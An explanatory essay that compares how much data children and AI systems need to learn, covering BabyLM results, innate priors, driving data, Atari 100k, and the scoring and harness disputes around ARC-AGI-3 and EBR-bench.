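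Models do much worse on harder grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who simply moved the first auxiliary verb would say "Is the boy who smiling can swim?", a mistake that children rarely make. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on 10 million to 50 million words barely beat chance on tests of such questions, and that more words within that range did not help. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a broader set of constructions that linguists argue about.

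This bears on Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from evidence alone, and so must be born with constraints on what grammars they consider. Some researchers think language models have refuted him. Bazin and colleagues reply that models do well on these constructions only after reading far more text than a person ever encounters, which leaves his argument neither refuted nor confirmed.

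A model trained this way also cannot pick up a task from a few examples in its input, an ability called in-context learning that makes chatbots so flexible. The organizers wanted to test entrants on this in 2025 but decided against it because the ability does not emerge reliably from so little data. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits behind it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 14 to 28 times the number of words an average person hears by age twenty.

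Results on other abilities vary. On made-up verbs, where the model must choose a past tense for a word like "veed", scores stay flat for the first 10 to 50 million words and then start to improve. Models trained on 100 million words do far worse than children at noticing when a speaker says too little or something irrelevant. On the 2026 leaderboard, the leading models trained on 10 million words scored 36% to 41% on a test of everyday physical common sense, where guessing scores 37.5%. They scored 17% to 29% at keeping track of what is in a box after somebody moves things around. In Wilkins (2026), *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, Frank says that training GPT-2 on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator", whereas toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million.

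### Are the tests fair?

BLiMP is in one way easier than the judgment people can make, because models compare two sentences, while people can hear a single sentence and know that something is wrong with it. The best scores also come from models that learn by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, and these models are not built to produce speech from beginning to end. GPT-2, which predicts each word from the ones before it as chatbots do, scored only 75% after training on 100 million words.

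The training also gives models advantages that children lack. Choshen and colleagues justify repeated passes over the text partly on the grounds that people can learn again from their memories, but doubt that hundreds of repetitions are realistic. The text comes already divided into words, while an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. The 2024 winner drew a third of its training text from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style articles written by a large language model. That model had learned from far more data than a child gets, and some of its knowledge probably reached the winner through the articles.

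But the comparison is unfair to the models in other ways. BLiMP's human scores come from adults, who have heard much more than 10 million words. Bazin and colleagues defend using these scores by arguing that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after about 50 million words. This seems reasonable for the 100-million-word track but too strict for the 10-million-word one. A text-only model also cannot see what people are talking about, or ask questions and get answers. Scores on grammar and physical common sense give a fair picture of what a model learns from text alone, but they measure almost nothing of how a four-year-old uses language to negotiate with other people.

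### Is speech to children better training data?

Children might learn from fewer words because adults speak to them in ways that are better for learning. Parents speak to toddlers in short, repetitive sentences about things in front of them, and use more complicated sentences as the child grows.

In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained copies of GPT-2 on 29 million words from one of three sources: CHILDES, the standard archive of transcribed conversations with children; conversations GPT-4 had written for children of various ages; or the mixed BabyLM corpus. They tested grammar with Zorro, a test like BLiMP that uses words children know, and word meaning by comparing the models' word similarity scores with people's judgments.

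| Training data | Grammar (Zorro) | Agreement with people on word meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with children | 77.8% | 0.24 |
| Conversations written by GPT-4 | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| BabyLM mixture | 81.8% | 0.42 |

The model trained on real conversations did worst on both. Feng and colleagues also trained the model on the conversations in order of the child's age, in reverse order and in random order. Grammar scores after training on the real conversations were 73.5%, 74.2% and 74.8%, so starting with baby talk brought no benefit. Shuffling the sentences within each conversation slightly hurt performance. They concluded that children's advantage comes more from how they learn than from what they hear.

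By contrast, Poh, Tombolini and Barak (2025) cite several earlier studies in which models learned more from speech to children than from the same amount of other text. In their own experiment, *What did you say?*, they replaced some of the BabyLM corpus with simple parent-style questions and answers written by GPT-5. The model improved slightly on constructions related to questions, but its overall BLiMP score fell from 62.1% to 59.5%, probably because the text had become less varied. Across studies, Bazin and colleagues found no consistent effect in either direction.

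Transcripts, however, leave out tone of voice, pointing and the object under discussion, which may be what makes this speech useful to children. The experiments are good evidence that the words alone offer no special advantage, but much weaker evidence about the experience of being spoken to.

### Learning through a child's eyes

Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University gave an AI some of that experience. They used video from a light camera that one child wore on his head in weekly sessions between the ages of six and 25 months, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child* (2024). The footage ran to just over 60 hours and included about 250,000 words, counting repeats. It covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period and contained roughly 2% of the number of words an average child would have heard.

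Their network learned to match each video frame with the words spoken at that moment, and to distinguish that frame from frames that went with other words. It had no other labels for the objects it saw. Given a word and four pictures from the child's world, it picked the right picture about 62% of the time, against 25% by chance. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored about 67% on the same test. But with unfamiliar pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, the network trained on the child's data fell to about 35%.

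Lake took the result to mean that "we can get more with just learning than commonly thought". This is right for a few dozen common nouns, but the network did not learn to make sentences, and matching pictures with nouns is easier than learning what "want" or "tomorrow" means.

Giving BabyLM models pictures as well as text has had disappointing results. The organizers ran a track for captioned images, but no entry beat their baselines in 2024. The only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on vision tests, while the baselines scored about 50. A paper in *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* reports beating earlier baselines by blending the parameters of a model trained on images with those of one trained only on text, but it confirms that models trained with images tend to do worse on language alone. In another track, a larger model gave the learner feedback, loosely as a parent would, but this worked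 no better than training on plain text. Choshen and colleagues merged the image and feedback tracks into the ordinary tracks for 2026.

The set-up could easily explain these failures. Teams had to work with image data that the organizers had already processed, and captions on web pictures are not much like a parent naming things for a child. Sight and conversation may still help children learn efficiently, but nobody has yet shown this in a model of this size.

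### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed amount of text is to train on it repeatedly. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text improve a large model nearly as much as an equal amount of new text would. Further passes help less, and by about 40 they add almost nothing.

Rewriting can do better than repetition. In 2025, Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which works in stages:

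1. They search the training set for pairs of documents on similar subjects.
2. They train a model to write one document of each pair when given the other.
3. They run that model over the whole training set to produce new documents, and train the final model on the old and new text together.

The new text adds no outside facts, but it spells out connections between documents that ordinary training ignores. With models of 3 and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens of training, the method beat simple repetition. On question answering, it achieved up to 60% of the improvement gained from 20 times as much real text. Finding the pairs and writing the documents takes a lot of extra computation.

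Gains at the scale of a child's data have been small so far. The last round of improvements to Qiushi Engine's BabyLM model raised its average from 42.02 to 42.25. During that work, Yang and colleagues found that a model learns different things from exact repetition of a passage than from a paraphrase. They also found that a model can recover its score on familiar examples without being able to apply the same skill to new ones.

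AI companies have had little reason to push sample efficiency very far, because training on more web pages has usually been cheaper than learning more from each one, so there may be a lot left to find. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns from cellular automata before it saw any language. Cellular automata are grids of cells that change from step to step according to simple rules. Each pattern followed a different random rule, so the model could predict the next step only by working out the rule from earlier steps. It then learned from ordinary text about 1.5 times as fast, and predicted it up to 6% better by the usual measure. Starting with ten times as much web text instead helped less, which suggests that part of what a language model lacks at the start has nothing to do with language.

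## Is it fair to compare a child with an untrained network?

A child may inherit through evolution some of what a language model has to learn in training. The model starts with random parameters, whereas natural selection has shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. If that history counts as training, a child learns from far more than the 135 million words it hears by age twenty, and ratios of children's data to models' data leave out most of what the child starts with.

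In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) points out that many animals do difficult things with almost no experience. Spiders can hunt from birth, and colts can walk within hours. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by the other species still dig like their biological parents.

Zador describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution selects the brains of the animals that leave the most offspring. In the inner loop, each animal learns from its own experience. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both loops, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning", the usual term for learning from labelled examples.

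### How much can a genome hold?

The usual reply is that the genome is too small to contain much knowledge. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each holds two bits because it is one of four chemical letters. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 MB, which *Lost in translation* compares to the capacity of an old compact disc. Much of the genome isn't specific to the brain, because it builds and runs cells of any kind, even those of yeast. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB at one byte each, nearly 7,000 times as much as the whole genome.

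The brain's wiring is larger still. Zador assumes 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 synapses each. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a list of all the connections would take

10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

or about 460 TB. This is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording how strong each connection is. The worm *C. elegans* has no such problem. It has 302 neurons, so a full table of its connections needs only about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds 200 million.

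Evolution cannot have given people anything like a trained model's parameters. *The data black hole at the center of AI* concludes that evolution found good settings for the learner and good signals to learn from, while the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime. This seems right about specific knowledge, since no gene could contain English vocabulary or the meaning of a traffic light.

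However, the size of the genome is a poor measure of how much experience went into it. A four-digit combination holds only about 13 bits, but a thief may have to try 10,000 combinations to find it. Natural selection shaped the genome over what Zador estimates as quadrillions of animals. At five bits a word, the genome's 750 MB is also equivalent to 1.2 billion words of speech, about nine times what an average person hears by age twenty. Even 1% of the genome could hold as much information as 12 million words, although of a very different kind.

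### Wiring, learning rules and rewards

A short rule can specify a large structure. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a regular grid of any size. Real neurons find many of their partners through molecules on their surfaces, and the cortex seems to repeat similar circuits many times.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether such rules could pass on a skill by training a small network to act as a genome for a larger one. They gave each neuron in the larger network a short binary label. The small network took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, used it to build a new large network, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.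 They then tested the final large network without further training.

| Task | How much smaller the "genome" was | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| The same | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on each task. The large network played a video game almost perfectly from the start, and its genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

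But the network built from the genome did not learn faster. It started at a higher score, then improved along the same curve as a network that had been trained from random numbers to that score. The evidence on new tasks was mixed. A genome from the photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, the same as copying all the connections directly. A genome from handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognize clothes.

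Compression may also favour simpler solutions. A simulated cheetah that learned to run without a genome often found odd tricks, such as sliding on its back. With a genome, it ran normally, and it adapted sooner when Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by 50%. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), connections generated through a bottleneck stayed simple over a long series of tasks, while directly trained connections became more complex for the last ones.

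These experiments show that a small code can carry a large amount of useful structure, but not that evolution did it this way. The method passes on what each generation learned, which real genes don't do, and its compression is still far below the 600,000-fold that a human brain would need.

Genes could also specify the rules by which connections change with experience. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) uses evolution to find a compact set of such rules for a large network. Inherited learning rules would affect sample efficiency more directly than a good starting point does.

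Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher who now runs the research organization Convergent Research, thinks the most important thing we inherit is a set of goals for learning. He told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that AI developers like mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution built many objectives for different parts of the brain and switched them on at different ages. Each would take very little code, so a small genome could hold thousands of them.

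A fixed objective also has to apply to things our ancestors never encountered. Marblestone takes his explanation of how it could from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Suppose an innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark skitters towards them. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from everything else the person knows, and comes to react to the word "spider" or to a book about spiders. The genes need to specify only the flinch and the predictor, because the person learns the associations with words and books.

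Catalogues of brain cells offer some support, since they include far more kinds of cell from the older regions below the cortex, where such signals would arise, than from the cortex itself. Innate circuits may need distinctive cells that can recognize each other, which would explain the difference, but knowing the cell types isn't enough to work out what the circuits do. Marblestone calls his view a hunch and wants a complete map of a mouse brain to test it.

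Byrnes puts more weight on the learning algorithm of the cortex, and he thinks the cortex starts out more or less random. If he is right, a newborn's cortex knows about as little as an untrained network, and the evolution objection is much weaker. The child would still have the better algorithm, but that is the difference a comparison of sample efficiency is supposed to detect.

### A video game without the clues

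People also bring what they have already learned to any new task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs platforms and ladders, avoids spikes and a hostile creature, picks up a key and opens a door. They then redrew the game to hide particular clues, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to finish quickly using the arrow keys.

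| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders all look different from one another | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
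| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes.

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, players wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. If the average leaves out the people who quit, it probably understates how hard that version was.

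To check that the new graphics were not just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller game to a program that learned by trial and error, with an added reward for exploring. The program needed about 4 million actions to solve the game with either normal or altered graphics, while human players needed about 3,000 with normal graphics and 6,500 with altered ones. The program needed more actions, nearly twice as many, only when similar things no longer looked alike. Its type of network is built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

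The experiment shows how unfair it is to compare an adult with an untrained program, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. Hiding all the clues made people about 11 times slower, while the program needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did on the smaller game. People made about 50 actions a second on that game. At that rate, the 20 minutes they took with the clues hidden comes to about 60,000 actions, still far fewer than the program's 4 million on an easier game. But the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Programs have also become much more efficient since 2018.

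Some of the most useful knowledge seems to come very early in life. Two-month-old infants already expect objects to move as connected wholes, and they begin grouping things by similarity at three to five months. They don't recognize individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. In the game, people struggled most without the clues that infants understand first. This suggests that evolution supplies part of this knowledge, though a two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at the world.

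Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another simple game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much, because it stumbled on hidden rewards.

### Learning to drive

Driving is a popular example of how much faster people learn than AI systems do. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's safety analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and Tesla's customers have supervised its self-driving software for about 10 billion miles. At the same speed, those distances would take about 9 million and 330 million hours.

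But the teenager has also spent 16 years, or about 80,000 waking hours, learning how objects move, judging distances, crossing roads and riding in cars. Not all of that time helps with driving, so the table also shows the ratios if a tenth of it does.

| Experience counted for the teenager | Waymo's hours ÷ teenager's | Tesla's hours ÷ teenager's |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of practice | 450,000 | 17 million |
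| A tenth of waking life, plus practice | 1,100 | 42,000 |
| All of waking life, plus practice | 110 | 4,200 |

The essay puts the remaining gap at three to four orders of magnitude or more. That estimate fits Tesla, but on the most generous count Waymo's gap is only about two orders of magnitude.

None of these figures is a good measure of training data. The companies do not train on every mile their cars drive, and most miles are uneventful, but Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The skill levels differ too. Waymo's analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, while a teenager with 20 hours of practice is worse than most human drivers. Roads, signs and cars also suit human eyes and reflexes, because people have spent a century redesigning them after accidents.

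The car's computer also handicaps the network by limiting its size. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 GB of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A brain has 3,000 to 30,000 times as many synapses. If driving followed the Chinchilla law for language models, going from 32 billion parameters to 10^14 would cut the data needed about eightfold, provided the smaller network was the right size for its data. Tesla's network is probably much too small for its data. If limited size caused nine tenths of the error that a larger network or more data could remove, a network of unlimited size could reach the same performance with 500 to 4,000 times less data, depending on which published constants are used. That would close most of the gap in the last row of the table. Nobody has shown that driving follows this law, but the limit on network size is a good reason not to treat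 the miles as a measure of the learning algorithm alone.

### Other explanations

For language, size seems to matter less, since the same law implies a saving of less than tenfold for a network of any size. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that the law is incomplete, and that a brain is an enormous network that makes large adjustments while learning from a small but varied set of experiences. Such a network would do badly until late in training and memorize little, but would end up generalizing much better than today's models. This hypothesis would explain a lot if someone demonstrated it in a large artificial network.

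Others point to how children interact with people. Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing language*, propose that children build up language actively as their social, mental and physical skills grow. A baby who points at a dog and hears its name gets the word when it is most useful. According to *Brains over Bots* (2025), from Caroline Rowland's Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years to acquire language. At the average rate at which people hear words, getting through the training text of Llama 3.1, a newer model, would take about 1.6 million years. Rowland and colleagues draw on wide-ranging research about how children learn, but their framework does not estimate how many words social interaction saves. The BabyLM teams that gave models feedback got no measurable benefit, although feedback on text is a poor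 substitute for interaction with a parent.

Choosing one's own experience has a clearer mathematical advantage. Suppose a learner must find a hidden cut-off between 1 and 1,000, and is told whether each number it sees is above or below it. A learner who always asks about the middle of the remaining range finds the cut-off in ten questions. A learner who receives numbers at random needs about 1,500 on average, because it must happen to see the two numbers on either side of the cut-off. Children can ask questions and go back to whatever puzzled them, whereas a language model in pretraining does not choose what it reads next. Real learning is much messier, and a learner loses part of the benefit by asking the wrong questions, as the players who went straight to the princess did.

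People and animals may also learn from experiences they replay or imagine. Some game-playing programs do this by learning a model of the game and practising inside it, so they need much less real play. Today's language models mostly learn from attempts they carry out. Byrnes objects that imagined practice should still count at least partly as experience. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, played about 40 million games against itself to learn chess, and calling all but a hundred of those games imaginary would not make it learn like a person. A person who spent all 80,000 waking hours of a childhood imagining one chess game a minute would get through only about 5 million. Byrnes also notes that someone lost in a memory is probably not paying much attention to the world, so in people replay takes the place of new experience.

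### Does the gap disappear?

According to a June 2026 argument, these factors together explain most of the apparent gap. Comparisons often pit a person with decades of experience against an untrained network, or a whole brain against a small network in a car. A trained model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from one example. Known techniques such as replay and learned world models could close much of the remaining gap, usually by using more computation. On this view, the gap doesn't show that AI lacks some major ingredient, or that a much better algorithm would let someone train a human-level AI on a single gaming computer.

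Byrnes does expect an algorithm like that. He agreed that comparing a teenager's 30 hours with Waymo's data is unfair, but said that a fair comparison still favours people, because no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he thinks, a company would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The reply was that a car's computer is too small for such a system, and that a greatly enlarged version of a current game-playing program had perhaps a 60% chance of matching a human driver after about two years of varied driving experience, though this is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment.

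Byrnes also thinks that brain size is a coherent but wrong explanation. Brains keep learning throughout life, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. If a child's sight counts as data, the images that models train on must count too, and sight cannot be the main explanation because blind people learn without it. He expects human-level AI to need little computation mainly because of his estimate of how much computation the brain does, so closing the data gap would not settle that disagreement.

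The argument holds against the most extreme ratios, but no measurement supports the claim about "most of the gap." For language, unlimited model size would cut the data needed by a factor of at most about 8.5, and repeated passes over the text by about four. If the two reductions multiply, they explain a factor of 34 out of the 83,000-fold difference in data between Llama 3.1 and an average twenty-year-old. Much of the rest reflects the model's broader knowledge, and some may reflect evolution or better teaching, but no experiment has measured how much each contributes.

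### Comparisons that hold up

An educated adult and a pretrained model can compete fairly on a task that is new to both, because both have already learned a great deal and the tester counts only the practice that follows. This also avoids the dispute over evolution. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that even if pretraining only makes up for evolution, that doesn't explain why a pretrained model then needs material from hundreds of experts to acquire one more skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers. Developers don't always need the experts, since a model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. But the question is a good one, and a test on new tasks can answer it.

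The other useful comparison is between two new learners given similar experience. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* argues that most artificial networks can't be compared directly with animals because they have no bodies and take in data passively. A better test would put an artificial animal in the same surroundings as a newborn one and let it move around and choose what to look at. BabyLM does something similar, but only with words.

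Evolution still gives the newborn an advantage in this comparison, so a network that does worse may have started with less rather than used a worse learning rule. Researchers can test this by giving the network innate structure, as Shuvaev and colleagues did, and measuring how much less data it then needs. Their network performed better at the start but learned no faster, so the ability to learn quickly may be the hardest part of a child's inheritance to reproduce.

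## Can AI now learn a new task with as little practice as a person?

Comparing how much practice people and AI need on a new task doesn't require counting their lifetime data. For most of AI's history, people needed far less practice. In July 2026 they still had a wide lead on two new tests designed to measure this, but they have since lost that lead on one test and most of it on the other.

### Two hours of Atari

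In 2015, DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. It started each game with random parameters and played for about 38 days of game time. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. With about 460 times as much practice, DQN scored at least three-quarters as high as the tester on more than half of the games.

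Researchers later turned the two hours into a limit. A benchmark called Atari 100k allows a program 100,000 moves in each of 26 games. Each move lasts four frames and the games run at 60 frames a second, so this is a little under two hours of play. To compare games with very different points systems, researchers calculate

normalized score = (program − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

A program that plays at random scores 0, and one that equals the human tester scores 1. EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, averaged about 2.4. It looks ahead in a learned model of the game before it moves, which helps it learn more from each real move.

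EfficientZero V2 still lost to the human on 11 of the 26 games. Its average is so high because normalized scores have no upper limit. A program that scores ten times as much as a person on one game and half as much on two others averages 3.7. Still, the program had the harder job, since only the human tester brought prior knowledge to the games. Its learning was also narrow, because after two hours of one game it had to start from nothing on the next.

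### Learning from the prompt

Language models reached fast learning another way. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input. If a prompt listed three invented words with their plurals and then a fourth word alone, the model would supply the fourth plural. Its parameters did not change. It only predicted the next token, but predicting well required continuing the pattern in the examples. Researchers at Anthropic have traced one mechanism behind this in small models. Parts of the network look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

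This in-context learning is sample-efficient, since a model can learn from a handful of examples what once took thousands. It also works on tasks much harder than forming plurals. In 2024, Google tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the web. The prompt contained a 500-page grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, but did worse in the other direction. Other researchers later found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated sentences and hardly any from the grammar's explanations. So the model probably learned from examples, as GPT-3 did, rather than from the textbook, as a student would.

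### Games without instructions

Learning a new language may be too favourable a test for a system whose earlier learning was mostly about language. ARC Prize built its third test, ARC-AGI-3, from things that no text explains. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out what the squares represent, what each action does and how to win. For example, a player might press an arrow key, see a block slide and a bar at the edge of the screen get shorter, and guess that the bar shows how many moves remain.

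The foundation has published 25 of the games, each with six to ten levels. It keeps the rest hidden so that, as Faisal explains, nobody can train a model to memorize them. The games are meant to require only knowledge that everyone has, such as the fact that objects persist and can block one another. This is an attempt to meet Chollet's condition that the person and the machine start from similar priors.

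To learn how much practice people need, the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each came for 90 minutes, received about $130 plus $5 for every game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. They got the same information as the AI systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that the foundation compares only first runs because later ones would partly measure memory.

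ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people beat each one. On the 25 public games, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Two of the games had only two winners each, out of 14 players in one and 12 in the other.

### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each level that the AI completes:

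level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI scores 1 for taking 10 actions, 0.25 for 20, and 0.01 for 100. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves does not lower the score.

A game's score is the weighted average of its levels. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, because the later levels show whether the player has mastered the game. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An AI takes 10 actions on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next two, and never finishes the last. Its score is

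(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 4.75 ÷ 15 ≈ 32%

Even if it had matched the baseline on all four levels, it could have scored only 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. The final result is the average over all games.

An AI that beats the baseline can score up to 1.15 on a level, which helps make up for a slow level elsewhere in the same game. It reaches that cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score on that level. The total score is also capped at 100%. A total near 100% therefore means that the AI played about as efficiently as the baseline or better, but doesn't show how much better.

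When ARC-AGI-3 launched, its human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize later found that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make that baseline unreachable, however well someone played afterwards. It switched to the median player and raised the cap on level scores, which together added only about half a percentage point to the results.

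ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. That median includes only people who finished the level. If two people finish a game and ten get stuck, the baseline for its last level is the slower of the two. On the hardest levels, the model is therefore compared with a select group of people, which makes the result more impressive than it sounds.

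### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best verified score on its semi-private set of unpublished games was 0.51%. By July it was 7.78%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September, ARC Prize reported two scores for Astra on the same set, 62.7% and 99.9%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher score and says the model "saturates" the test.

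The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction.

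OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on those games. People score so far below 100% largely because many never reach the last levels, which count the most.

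ARC Prize uses a plain harness to expose models' weaknesses and treat every company alike. That is a good way to compare models with one another, but OpenAI seems to have the better argument for comparing them with people, because a human player remembers what they were thinking a moment ago and both settings are general ones that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, is a harder case. It has the model write the game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything seen so far, and plan by running it. With two Claude models, Schema scored 99% on the public games. With GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 95%, while the same model scored 13% in the official harness. The model's parameters were the same in both harnesses, but people supplied the strategy in Schema, so part of the skill is theirs. Schema also replayed games on which it had scored under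 80%, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better score, while each human tester had one attempt.

Astra needed less help. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the board and planning moves. Moves it tries out in its reasoning do not count as actions. People can think ahead too, but a computer can follow far longer sequences without losing its place. Steven Byrnes thinks imagined practice should count at least partly, and by that standard Astra practised more than its action count suggests.

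Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) raised a different complaint, that OpenAI reports the best score from any effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. OpenAI discloses this in its announcement. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that rerunning tests under different conditions is quick and better for marketing. ARC Prize's own results show how much this affected the scores here.

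| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,100 | 98.6%, $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,300 | 98.4%, $18,100 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,700 | 99.9%, $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,100 | 98.4%, $19,300 |

Choosing the best setting added 24 points with the standard harness but at most 1.5 with the provider adapter. Longer reasoning also made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves and so made fewer requests.

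The runs still cost much more than paying people to play. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, if the foundation splits its 110 unpublished games evenly between the semi-private set and a fully private one. Human testers cost roughly $35 an attempt, if they played the unpublished games as often as the public ones and so tried about four games each per session.

Price is a poor guide to energy, but even if only 1% of the $340 went on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, each game would have used 34 kWh. A human body uses that much in two weeks, and the testers spent perhaps 20 minutes on a game. Astra has matched people in how much practice it needs on these tasks, but it probably still uses far more energy to run.

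A more serious doubt concerns what Astra had practised before the test. The foundation can hide its test games, but 25 games of the same kind are public, and a company could generate thousands more for training. If OpenAI did this, the test did not count all of Astra's practice. The result would still have some value, since Astra had to work out the rules of each hidden game, but a person who had spent a month on such puzzles would also beat the median tester.

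### A board game played ten times

The ARC games take minutes, but much of what people learn, including most jobs, takes weeks and improves with repetition. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests for this kind of learning with a fairly obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers, in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The game uses cards for almost everything, so a model that interprets pictures badly is not at much of a disadvantage. The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which contain 21 objectives and take an experienced player two to four hours. A model plays them ten times. The first eight are practice, and its score is the better of the last two. It can consult the rules and the map and keep notes. Its notes are its only way to keep specific facts when the software summarizes its history.

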